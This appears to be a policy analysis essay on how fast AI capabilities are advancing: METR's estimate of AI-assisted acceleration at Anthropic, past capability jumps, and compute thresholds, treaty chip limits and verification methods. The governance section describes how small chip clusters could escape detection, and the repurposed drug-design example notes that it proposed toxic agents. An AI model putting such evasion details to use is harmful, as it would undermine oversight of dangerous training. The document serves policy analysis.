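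METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Anthropic may well have trained on more compute each year, but the growth rate did not rise in a way that could explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

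The 80% applies to the acceleration, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI assistance would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, or about 38% of the current pace. People still directed the research. Staff told METR that the gain came mainly from AI systems helping researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for themselves. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.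 The difference between 12-fold and twofold could come from exaggeration, from waiting for experiments to finish, or from employees using the extra capacity on less important work.

METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This counts against the view that a shortage of chips for experiments is already holding back the largest developers. But METR is not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the 11 weeks. Evidence from Anthropic also doesn't show what a group with thirty chips could do.

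### How much weight the acceleration can bear

Lorica notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR adds models from other developers. The drop could mean that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals in some respects, or that it accelerated more than they did.

Anthropic gave an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not yet released. If only public models were included, one large improvement when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models could have explained the data, with no lasting change in pace.

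*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a combination of a one-time jump and a faster pace fits quite well. On this reading, progress jumped once with Mythos and then continued at 1.63 times the earlier pace. This is an informal exercise on a handful of points, but the distinction matters for forecasts because a company can repeat a faster pace every year but not a one-time jump.

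The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline. Ho and colleagues found that, across the industry, the most capable models began improving nearly twice as fast in April 2024, going from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. METR's comparison period starts at about the same time, so it would be a fast baseline for the industry. It may still have been a slow period for Anthropic, since METR lists an unusually low growth rate between 2023 and 2025 as a reason it might be overestimating the acceleration.

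Statistical methods of this kind also produce false alarms. Ho and colleagues tested theirs on simulated data and found that it usually detected a real doubling within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of cases where the simulated pace had not changed. METR used a different analysis and gives an interval that excludes 1, so the 38% rate does not apply directly to its result. Still, the risk of false alarms makes the internal records more important than the shape of the publicly visible curve, and few of those records are public.

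The acceleration surprised even people who had paid close attention. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold for the year. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions match his own but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. It also quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

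In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### From benchmark scores to compute savings

If benchmark scores began to rise twice as fast, this would imply that the yearly saving from better methods had much more than doubled, because scores on the index rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose that each year better methods used to multiply effective compute by *r* and larger training runs multiplied it by *c*, for a total factor of *rc*. If scores now rise *m* times as fast, effective compute must grow by a factor of (*rc*)^*m* each year. If *c* has not changed, better methods must now multiply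 it by (*rc*)^*m*/*c*.

The table shows the result when *c* is 5, the approximate yearly growth of frontier training runs.

| Acceleration in scores (*m*) | New yearly saving if it was 3-fold before | New yearly saving if it was 6-fold before |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4-fold | 8-fold |
| 1.4 | 9-fold | 23-fold |
| 1.9 | 34-fold | 128-fold |

The bottom row is hard to believe, because a 128-fold reduction in compute every year would let Anthropic retrain last year's best model with less than 1% of its original compute. Part of the rise in scores probably comes from changes that do not reduce the compute needed to train a model to a fixed capability, such as letting models reason for longer or collecting training data for the kinds of task in the index. The index is also weighted towards tasks whose answers are easy to check.

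Even so, the change in the middle row would be large. If the acceleration is 1.4, a developer that used to cut the compute a capability needs 3-fold a year now cuts it 9-fold. Frontier progress in 2026 might then be as fast as catch-up progress seemed to be a year or two earlier.

Outsiders don't benefit from any of this immediately, because Anthropic keeps its methods secret.

### How far behind the followers are

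Lag figures measure how long capabilities take to spread, by whatever route. The lag among the leading developers is short. When Ho and colleagues ranked the models available in late 2025, the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other and included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. At 0.55 units a year, that is a little over four months.

Open-weight models were not much further behind. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they took around three months on average to match the best closed models on its index (*Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*). Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025) found that a single high-end gaming GPU could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months before. Both estimates are more than a year old and predate most of the acceleration at Anthropic,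 so the lags may have grown or shrunk.

These waits are much shorter than those for actors who train a model themselves, which range from about one to nine years depending on the rate of progress. They are shorter because a few well-funded developers pay for the training and choose to publish their weights. If those developers stopped publishing, an actor without a data centre would have to wait for training to become affordable.

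A lag measured in months also doesn't show how large the gap in capability is. If frontier models improve twice as fast and open-weight models stay three months behind, the gap doubles, but open-weight models would still reach a given dangerous capability three months after its release in a frontier model.

Estimates of how long open-weight models take to match a company's model usually count from the model's release, not from the end of its training. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that completed training between July and October 2026. If a company held a model for six months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matched it three months after release, the company would have had the capability to itself for nine months. Defenders would benefit from that time only if they knew about the model and had access to it.

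Benchmarks may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, for the same reason that they can exaggerate catch-up progress. An open-weight model that matches a closed one on a benchmark index may be less reliable over a long task, such as an attack with many steps. A short lag on the index is therefore good evidence that ordinary skills spread quickly, but weaker evidence that the hardest dangerous ones do.

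### Measurements that would narrow the range

An experiment could settle the dispute over scale. Researchers would take complete training recipes from several years, use each to train models at several compute budgets, and compare the models on the same tests. At $200,000 per 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $6,700 and a run of 10^23 about $67,000, so a university could afford runs at the sizes that matter for small actors. A run of 10^25 would cost nearly $7 million, and the comparison needs several, so only a large developer or a government could test whether the savings keep growing at that size.

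Trying to match an existing model with less compute would show whether the low or the high estimates are closer. Suppose a developer releases a model today and states that it took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A year later, other teams try to match it as cheaply as they can. If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, they will need about 10^24 FLOP, or $670,000. If it falls 6-fold, the cost is $330,000, and if it falls 60-fold, $33,000. If some teams could train on a stronger model's outputs and others could not, the difference in the compute they needed would show how much of catch-up progress comes from distillation.

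For this to work, developers would have to publish how much compute they used for training, and fewer now do. The tests would also have to be new, so that nobody could prepare training data for them, and they should include tasks close to the dangerous capabilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software. Every estimate above applies to such capabilities only if the compute they need falls at the same rate as it does for mathematics and general knowledge, and nobody has yet measured whether it does.

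Later scores will help explain why the frontier rate accelerated at Anthropic. If the acceleration was mostly a jump from one new family of models, Anthropic's scores should return towards the older trend during 2027. If AI assistance caused it, the faster pace should continue or increase, and similar assessments should also find an acceleration at other developers that rely as heavily on their own models.

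## Whether known methods have produced sudden jumps

A yearly rate of progress averages over good and bad years, so it doesn't show how much capability a single method can add at once. Premise 3 of the argument for having controls ready depends on how large these jumps can be, because someone could close the gap without noticing the danger only if a familiar method could do much more than people thought. Several methods of the past decade were public for some time before anyone found out what they could do.

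### From the transformer to GPT-3

Researchers at Google published the transformer in June 2017 as a method for machine translation. From 2018 OpenAI used it to train models that only predict the next word fragment. In May 2020 it announced GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but was otherwise little changed. Gwern calls GPT-3's architecture obsolete and its training method the simplest possible in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on the announcement.

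GPT-3 mainly added compute. Training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 8,000 times as much as all the experiments in the original transformer paper. Gwern estimated that the run cost about $5 million. At $200,000 per 3 × 10^23 FLOP, it would now cost about $210,000.

OpenAI had published curves relating prediction error to compute, and GPT-3's error fell in line with them, although Gwern and many others had expected the gains to shrink. But nobody had predicted that GPT-3 would learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern notes that scores on standard language tests showed little sign of this ability either.

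He suggests a mechanism for such surprises. Early in training, memorising is easiest, so a network might store the answers to common sums. As the data grow, storing every answer takes too much of the network's capacity, and a general procedure for addition predicts the text better. The network may then switch to the procedure fairly abruptly, even though its average error over all text has barely changed.

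A steady improvement can also look sudden because many tasks require a long series of correct steps. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 36% of the time, and at 99% per step, 82% of the time.

The transformer therefore did have a large capability that went undiscovered for about three years. However, GPT-2 had already shown part of it, and only an organisation with millions of dollars to spend could have found the rest.

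### Prediction error and new abilities

OpenAI published much more evidence on this relationship in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models (models before post-training) from GPT-3.5 onwards. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI kept out of the training data.

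Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Repeating this for every token in the text gives

log-perplexity = −(1/*t*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *t* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position *i*. The middle column of the table converts each value back into an average probability (a geometric mean).

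| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | New results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | about 50% | Unknown |

These small differences multiply over a passage. When loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76 nats per token, the correct 100-token continuation becomes about 3.3 million (e^15) times as likely. Most of the gain probably comes from a minority of difficult tokens, since even a weak model can predict easy ones such as a closing bracket.

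Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. Yudkowsky argued the same in 2021, and OpenAI's account supports him on this point. It also supports a version of the claim about hidden capability, since OpenAI kept improving one familiar measure and found new abilities afterwards. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

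However, 0.76 is the level of the model OpenAI upgraded to before the mathematical results began, not a measured threshold. The ability could have appeared anywhere between the previous model's level and that one. Mowshowitz also questions whether the lower error caused the mathematical results, because nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, may distort comparisons over time. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* explains that the number of tokens in the perplexity formula varies between tokenizers even when the text is identical. Suppose one tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and another into 900, and the model gives the whole file the same probability both times. A log-perplexity of 0.91 with the first tokenizer becomes 1.01 with the second.

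OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and usually produces fewer tokens, so without a correction, the later models would look worse than they are. This error could hide some progress after GPT-4, but it couldn't explain the steep improvement in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

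Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that it used little held-out data. Since every model is tested on the same text, random error should affect comparisons between models less than it affects each score. A bigger problem is that one company's code may not represent other kinds of text. A developer could improve a model's score by training it on more code, without improving it at anything else. Pachocki himself warns that code is a poor test for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

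Outside comparisons are only beginning. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's test text and the same tokenizer, and described this as close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Google DeepMind researchers cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* caution that a low score doesn't prove a model's answers are accurate.

Nobody knows the lowest possible error either, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. If the minimum were 0.60, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove about half of the avoidable error, but if it were 0.30, only about a quarter. Pachocki expects each small reduction in error to bring a larger jump in ability as models approach the minimum.

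Raschka wants to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement in 2026 came from larger runs and how much from better methods. Pachocki attributes most of the improvement to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation.

### From o1 to R1

The biggest gap in log-perplexity as a measure is that it misses improvements made after pretraining. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, although the larger GPT-4.5, released between them, did better. Yet Ho and colleagues measured a large rise in capability from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Most of this gain came from post-training, above all from reasoning models.

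The ingredients of reasoning models were public by 2022. Reinforcement learning was already decades old. In January 2022, Google researchers showed that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. Two months later, Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, which trains a model on its own written reasoning whenever that reasoning leads to the right answer. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, two and a half years after STaR.

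OpenAI added large-scale reinforcement learning, with long chains of reasoning in which the model could go back and correct itself. According to Pachocki, GPT-4 could already reason usefully in steps, and this motivated OpenAI to train for it directly. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a finished model had some of this ability for about eighteen months before OpenAI made full use of it. Even so, the result was not obvious beforehand. In a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, three OpenAI researchers describe moments of sudden insight while developing o1, including the discovery that performance kept improving as the model used more compute to think.

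OpenAI didn't publish its training method, but four months later DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar scores, and published the method behind it. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a comparable method in the same week. Knowing that such training worked may have helped both companies.

DeepSeek's most informative experiment left out human examples of reasoning. The team gave the base model of DeepSeek-V3 problems with checkable answers and rewarded correct answers in the required format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later reported that the reasoning training behind R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours ($294,000), roughly 5% of the GPU-hours it had used for DeepSeek-V3.

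This is the clearest case of a cheap addition to a known method bringing a large gain across many tasks, though it was cheap only for someone who already had a strong base model. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on the same test after DeepSeek applied similar reinforcement learning to it, whereas a model of the same size trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6%. In January 2025, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a number game called Countdown for about $30. Their model with half a billion parameters only guessed, while models with 1.5 billion or more began to search for solutions and check them.

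The jump was also limited in size. Epoch AI's central estimate was that o1's reasoning helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If the compute used in training runs grows fivefold a year and better methods cut the compute needed sixfold a year, effective compute grows 30-fold a year. A tenfold gain then equals ln(10)/ln(30) years, or about eight months, of ordinary progress. Greenblatt's scenario of a sudden jump required at least two years' worth.

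### Recurrent depth and GPT-6 Astra

In an ordinary transformer, data pass once through each layer before the model produces a token. In a looped transformer, a group of layers processes its own output several times. Looping, also called recurrent depth, lets the model do more steps of calculation without more weights.

The idea of running a model's layers repeatedly goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. In 2025 Google researchers reported that a model with *k* layers, run *L* times, could come close to an ordinary model with *k* × *L* layers on many reasoning tasks. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained on 800 billion tokens. Its general performance was close to that of an early OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, and it did better on reasoning tests when it ran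 more loops.

新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, says that this small model achieved results worthy of a 50-billion-parameter one. In the paper, that figure refers to computation: after enough loops, the small model performs as many operations per token as a model of that size. Looping saves memory, which matters to someone with one or two chips, but it doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

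Two days before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. OpenAI has not confirmed this. According to 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, Pachocki replied that the computation graphs of current frontier models, including Astra, are no more than twice as deep as GPT-4's. Depth here is the number of calculations that must be done in sequence to produce one token. Some looping would fit within that limit, since a network with half of GPT-4's layers could run all of them four times. But his statement is hard to reconcile with dozens of passes through a large network. Mint says only that Astra "reportedly" uses the method, and Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, calls the claims about its architecture rumours.

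If the report is true, eight years passed between the idea of recurrent depth and its use in a leading model. Nobody outside OpenAI could say how much the idea contributed, because the company hasn't published Astra's training compute or any comparison with an unlooped version. So although Astra's score on a prominent test did jump, the case isn't evidence that recurrent depth caused the jump.

That test is ARC-AGI-3, which places a model in unfamiliar games without instructions. Raschka gives 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.9% for Astra. But Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that let it keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% in the standard setup, which deletes that reasoning after each move. Changing the surrounding software therefore raised the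 score by 37 percentage points without changing the weights. Astra improved much less on its predecessor in OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, from 65.7% to 72.6%.

### New ideas in very small models

Byrnes's scenario depends on a new idea that works with little compute, and two models from 2025 seemed to offer one. The first, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) from the start-up Sapient Intelligence, had only 27 million parameters. Its developers reported that it scored about 40% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, higher than several leading language models at the time. They attributed this score to a design loosely based on the brain, in which a slow planning module directs a fast module that works out details.

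ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested the model on hidden puzzles. It scored 32%, a strong result for its size, and 2% on the harder second version of the benchmark. ARC Prize then changed parts of the model one at a time. An ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well, so the brain-like design had contributed little. The model gained more from a simpler feature, an outer loop in which it repeatedly revises its own answer.

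The model also depended heavily on training with material from the test puzzles. Each ARC puzzle comes with a few solved demonstrations, and HRM trained on the demonstrations from the puzzles it would be tested on, though not on the test answers. When ARC Prize trained it on those demonstrations alone, without the hundreds of other puzzles, its score on the public test set fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of its skill was specific to the puzzles it was tested on. HRM also attaches a learned label to every puzzle and can't attempt one whose label wasn't in its training data.

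In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). She replaced HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network and kept the repeated revision. TRM has 7 million parameters and did better than HRM. ARC Prize measured its score at 40% on the first benchmark and 6.2% on the second. Training took a few days on four H100s, which uses at most about 10^21 FLOP and costs less than $1,000.

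A single researcher with four chips had thus beaten much larger systems on a test designed to measure reasoning about new problems. But TRM needs separate training for each type of puzzle, and it can't hold a conversation, write software or apply what it learned from mazes to Sudoku. Anyone who looked only at the score could have missed these limits and taken TRM for the start of Byrnes's new paradigm. The result is good evidence that small models can be very efficient specialists, but almost no evidence that they generalise.

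A record from October 2026 shows a jump at even lower cost. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible on eight H100s. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports cutting the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model hints based on n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. Language researchers have used n-gram statistics since the mid-20th century. Earlier changes since the start of 2025 had together cut the time from 214.2 seconds to 39.9, and most of them saved less than 5% each.

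Brunborg reports that one combination of old ideas achieved a sixfold gain, slightly more than the previous 22 months of work had produced. On this narrow measure, that is close to Greenblatt's standard of two years' progress at once. But the target is a level of prediction error, which a model can reach by looking up common phrases without getting better at anything harder. Larger models have already learned most common phrases, so the benefit may shrink with scale, unlike the transformer's.

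### A drug-design program with a new purpose

A capability can also become dangerous when someone changes a finished system's purpose. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise at a small American pharmaceutical company whose program proposed new molecules as possible medicines and normally avoided toxic ones. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, the researchers had it look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours on the company's own server, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including known chemical weapons and many unfamiliar compounds.

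The addition changed the objective but required no new method and hardly any compute. Nobody at the company had foreseen it. The researchers wrote that they had spent decades using computers to improve health and had been naive about misuse. This is the best-documented example of people being close to a dangerous capability without noticing.

However, the capability was narrow and partly hypothetical. The toxicity figures were predictions, and the team did not make or test any of the molecules. Someone who wanted to use such a list would still have to find out which predictions were right, obtain the materials and make the compound, all without the program's help.

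### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in technology more generally, examining 37 trends for *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). It measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 40 at once, the jump counted as 20 years.

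The researchers found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at once on some measure. One was the development of nuclear weapons, which raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive. Another was the use of a new class of materials in 1987, which raised the highest temperature at which a superconductor works. Large jumps therefore do happen, but they are uncommon, and probably rarer than in this sample, because the researchers deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain some.

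Many of the jumps were in a single physical quantity, where a new principle could completely replace an old one. Progress in AI has looked more gradual by the same standard. AI Impacts also examined AlexNet, the neural network that won a 2012 image-recognition contest by a wide margin and persuaded much of the field to adopt deep learning. AlexNet too combined old ideas with more compute and data, but its improvement on the contest's error rate was equal to less than ten years of earlier progress.

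The method is sensitive to the choice of baseline. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by 0.15 over several models in 2026, which would count as an enormous jump compared with the nearly flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The fall looks much less unusual compared with the difference of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within a few months of each other.

### Which jumps are documented

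| Case | Idea public | Result | What was added | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer to GPT-3 | 2017 | 2020 | Scale | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Reasoning models | 2022 | 2024 (o1), 2025 (R1) | Large-scale reinforcement learning | For R1, about 5% on top of a strong base model |
| Recurrent depth in Astra (unconfirmed) | 2018 | 2026 | A frontier-scale model | Unpublished |
| HRM and TRM | Repeated revision, 2025 | 2025 | Training on the test puzzles' demonstrations | For TRM, at most about 10^21 FLOP |
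| N-gram hints | Mid-20th century | 2026 | Combination with a small transformer | At most about 10^17 FLOP |
| Drug-design program | Existing tool | 2022 | A new objective | Hours on one server |

Known methods have produced surprising new abilities when scaled up, and large gains when developers trained an already strong model in a new way. People have also turned a specialised program to a harmful purpose with very little effort, and found sudden reductions in the compute needed for very small training runs. But every gain in general ability depended on a model that had taken at least 10^23 FLOP to train, and the jumps that needed little compute were confined to one kind of task. Byrnes's scenario requires a jump in general ability at low compute, and none has been documented.

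The absence of such a discovery so far is only moderate evidence against Byrnes's view. If the chance of one had been the same in each of the nine years since the transformer, the probability of seeing none would be 13% with a yearly chance of 20%, and 63% with a yearly chance of 5%. The record therefore counts against a high yearly chance but is compatible with his forecast of 5 to 25 years.

Pachocki thinks the chance of a sudden jump could soon rise. He notes that deep learning researchers have often overlooked simple insights for years. After seeing his company's models resolve a series of open mathematical problems, he can imagine a similarly rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, though he acknowledges that the need for experiments would slow these advances in a way that it doesn't slow mathematics. For now, the better-documented danger is a cheap improvement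 to an expensive model, which small actors can attempt on any strong open-weight model.

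## Limits on computing power, and how long they would last

Since large jumps in general ability have so far taken at least 10^23 FLOP of training, a government could try to prevent the next one by controlling who performs that much computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why this is easier than controlling data, algorithms or finished models: large training runs use enough electricity for outsiders to detect them, governments can block chip sales to particular buyers, and regulators can count operations.

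Advanced AI chips also depend on very few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. A factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today.

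A limit on compute works only while a dangerous system takes more compute to train than people can gather unnoticed. How long it lasts therefore depends on how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed and how small a cluster of chips governments can detect.

### Thresholds already in law

The best-known threshold in force is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), developers of models above that threshold must meet transparency and incident-reporting rules and face penalties of up to $1 million.

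The United States also had a federal threshold from October 2023 until January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. AlphaFold's training run would still have been a thousand times below the lower threshold.

None of these rules forbids a training run. They also rely on figures that developers report themselves, and Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check such figures. The United Kingdom has no threshold and tests models by voluntary agreement.

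A fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Training runs keep growing, so a threshold that once covered only the largest models covers more models each year, and some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP for this reason. Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach existing capabilities with less computing power, which can put capable models below the threshold. If the computing power needed fell threefold each year, then after three years a developer could match GPT-4 with about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. Two strong open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), were already below it.

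Raising the threshold makes sense if the aim is to limit the paperwork to a few leading developers, but keeping a given capability under supervision requires lowering it.

### A treaty that counts chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI researchers' draft treaty on which Barnett bases his plan, goes much further than any existing law. The United States and China would lead the agreement, other countries would join, and a shared technical body would run it. The treaty's rules for training AI depend on the size of the training run.

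| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with prior approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. MIRI's researchers set the limit low to leave a margin for better methods.

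In the middle band, a developer would have to give the technical body supervised access to all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training run in writing before it began. They would check that it used only methods from an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

Inspectors can't see the total size of a run from outside, so the treaty also limits how fast anyone can compute without supervision. The limit applies to any set of AI chips that is faster than 16 of Nvidia's H100s or has more than their combined memory of 1,280 GB. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, work together on a task, or exchange data between machines at more than 25 gigabits per second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would exceed the limit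 by accident.

Governments would have 120 days to find all covered clusters and bring them into declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they are and be monitored. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would update their registers every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and treat broken chips as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction.

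MIRI's researchers also give a more gradual schedule, which starts with the largest clusters. They assume that chips run at half their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time needed for 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

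Clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer would be registered at about the time they could complete a forbidden run. However, the last row conflicts with the treaty text's 120-day deadline. MIRI's researchers evidently doubt that governments could find the smallest covered clusters that quickly.

New chips would be easier to control. Inspectors would track each one from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty.

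### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, tracking new chips, and finding chips that already exist outside the system. They ask how far the threshold can fall before each task becomes infeasible. The first two should remain possible at low thresholds, because inspectors at a monitored site can always cut the power and new chips come from only a few factories. Finding hidden chips becomes infeasible first, because a small cluster in an ordinary building looks like any other equipment.

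Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than a few kitchen ovens. To find a site that small, governments would have to rely on sales records, informants and inspections, but such a site leaves few records and employs few people who could report it.

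Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and Koopmanschap and Barten use its data to estimate how many chips governments would have to look for. Researchers using public sources have traced 15.7 million to a company that owns them, but have located the buildings for only 15%. Of the other 4.5 million, they attribute 1.1 million to China, and 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The researchers looked only for large facilities, and governments could demand far more information. But a government that found 99.9% of all chips would still be missing about 20,000, and a thousand chips as fast as H100s could complete a forbidden run in 12 days.

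The problem of finding existing chips would shrink with time if governments kept control of new production, since AI chips typically last only a few years. The treaty would therefore be weakest just after it began. Delaying it makes that period more dangerous, because each year adds more chips to find.

### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors who have found a data centre still have to tell forbidden training from permitted use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which the operator records what every chip did, and inspectors rerun a sample of the recorded jobs on a computer that both sides trust. If the operator can account for nearly all its chip-hours, too few remain for a large secret training run.

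Limiting the connections between chips is a simpler method. Chips in a training run have to exchange large updates constantly, whereas a finished model that answers questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still serve users but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing any code.

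Software can also classify what chips are doing from their power use and network traffic. In one test, classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But this was in a cooperative setting, and Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against operators who try to disguise their work.

The least intrusive option would be a chip that monitors itself. In one design, each chip contains 10,000 small security circuits that use up an allowance as the chip computes, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. No working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have the feature. Until then, the treaty would depend on people and cameras in data centres, or on switching the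 chips off.

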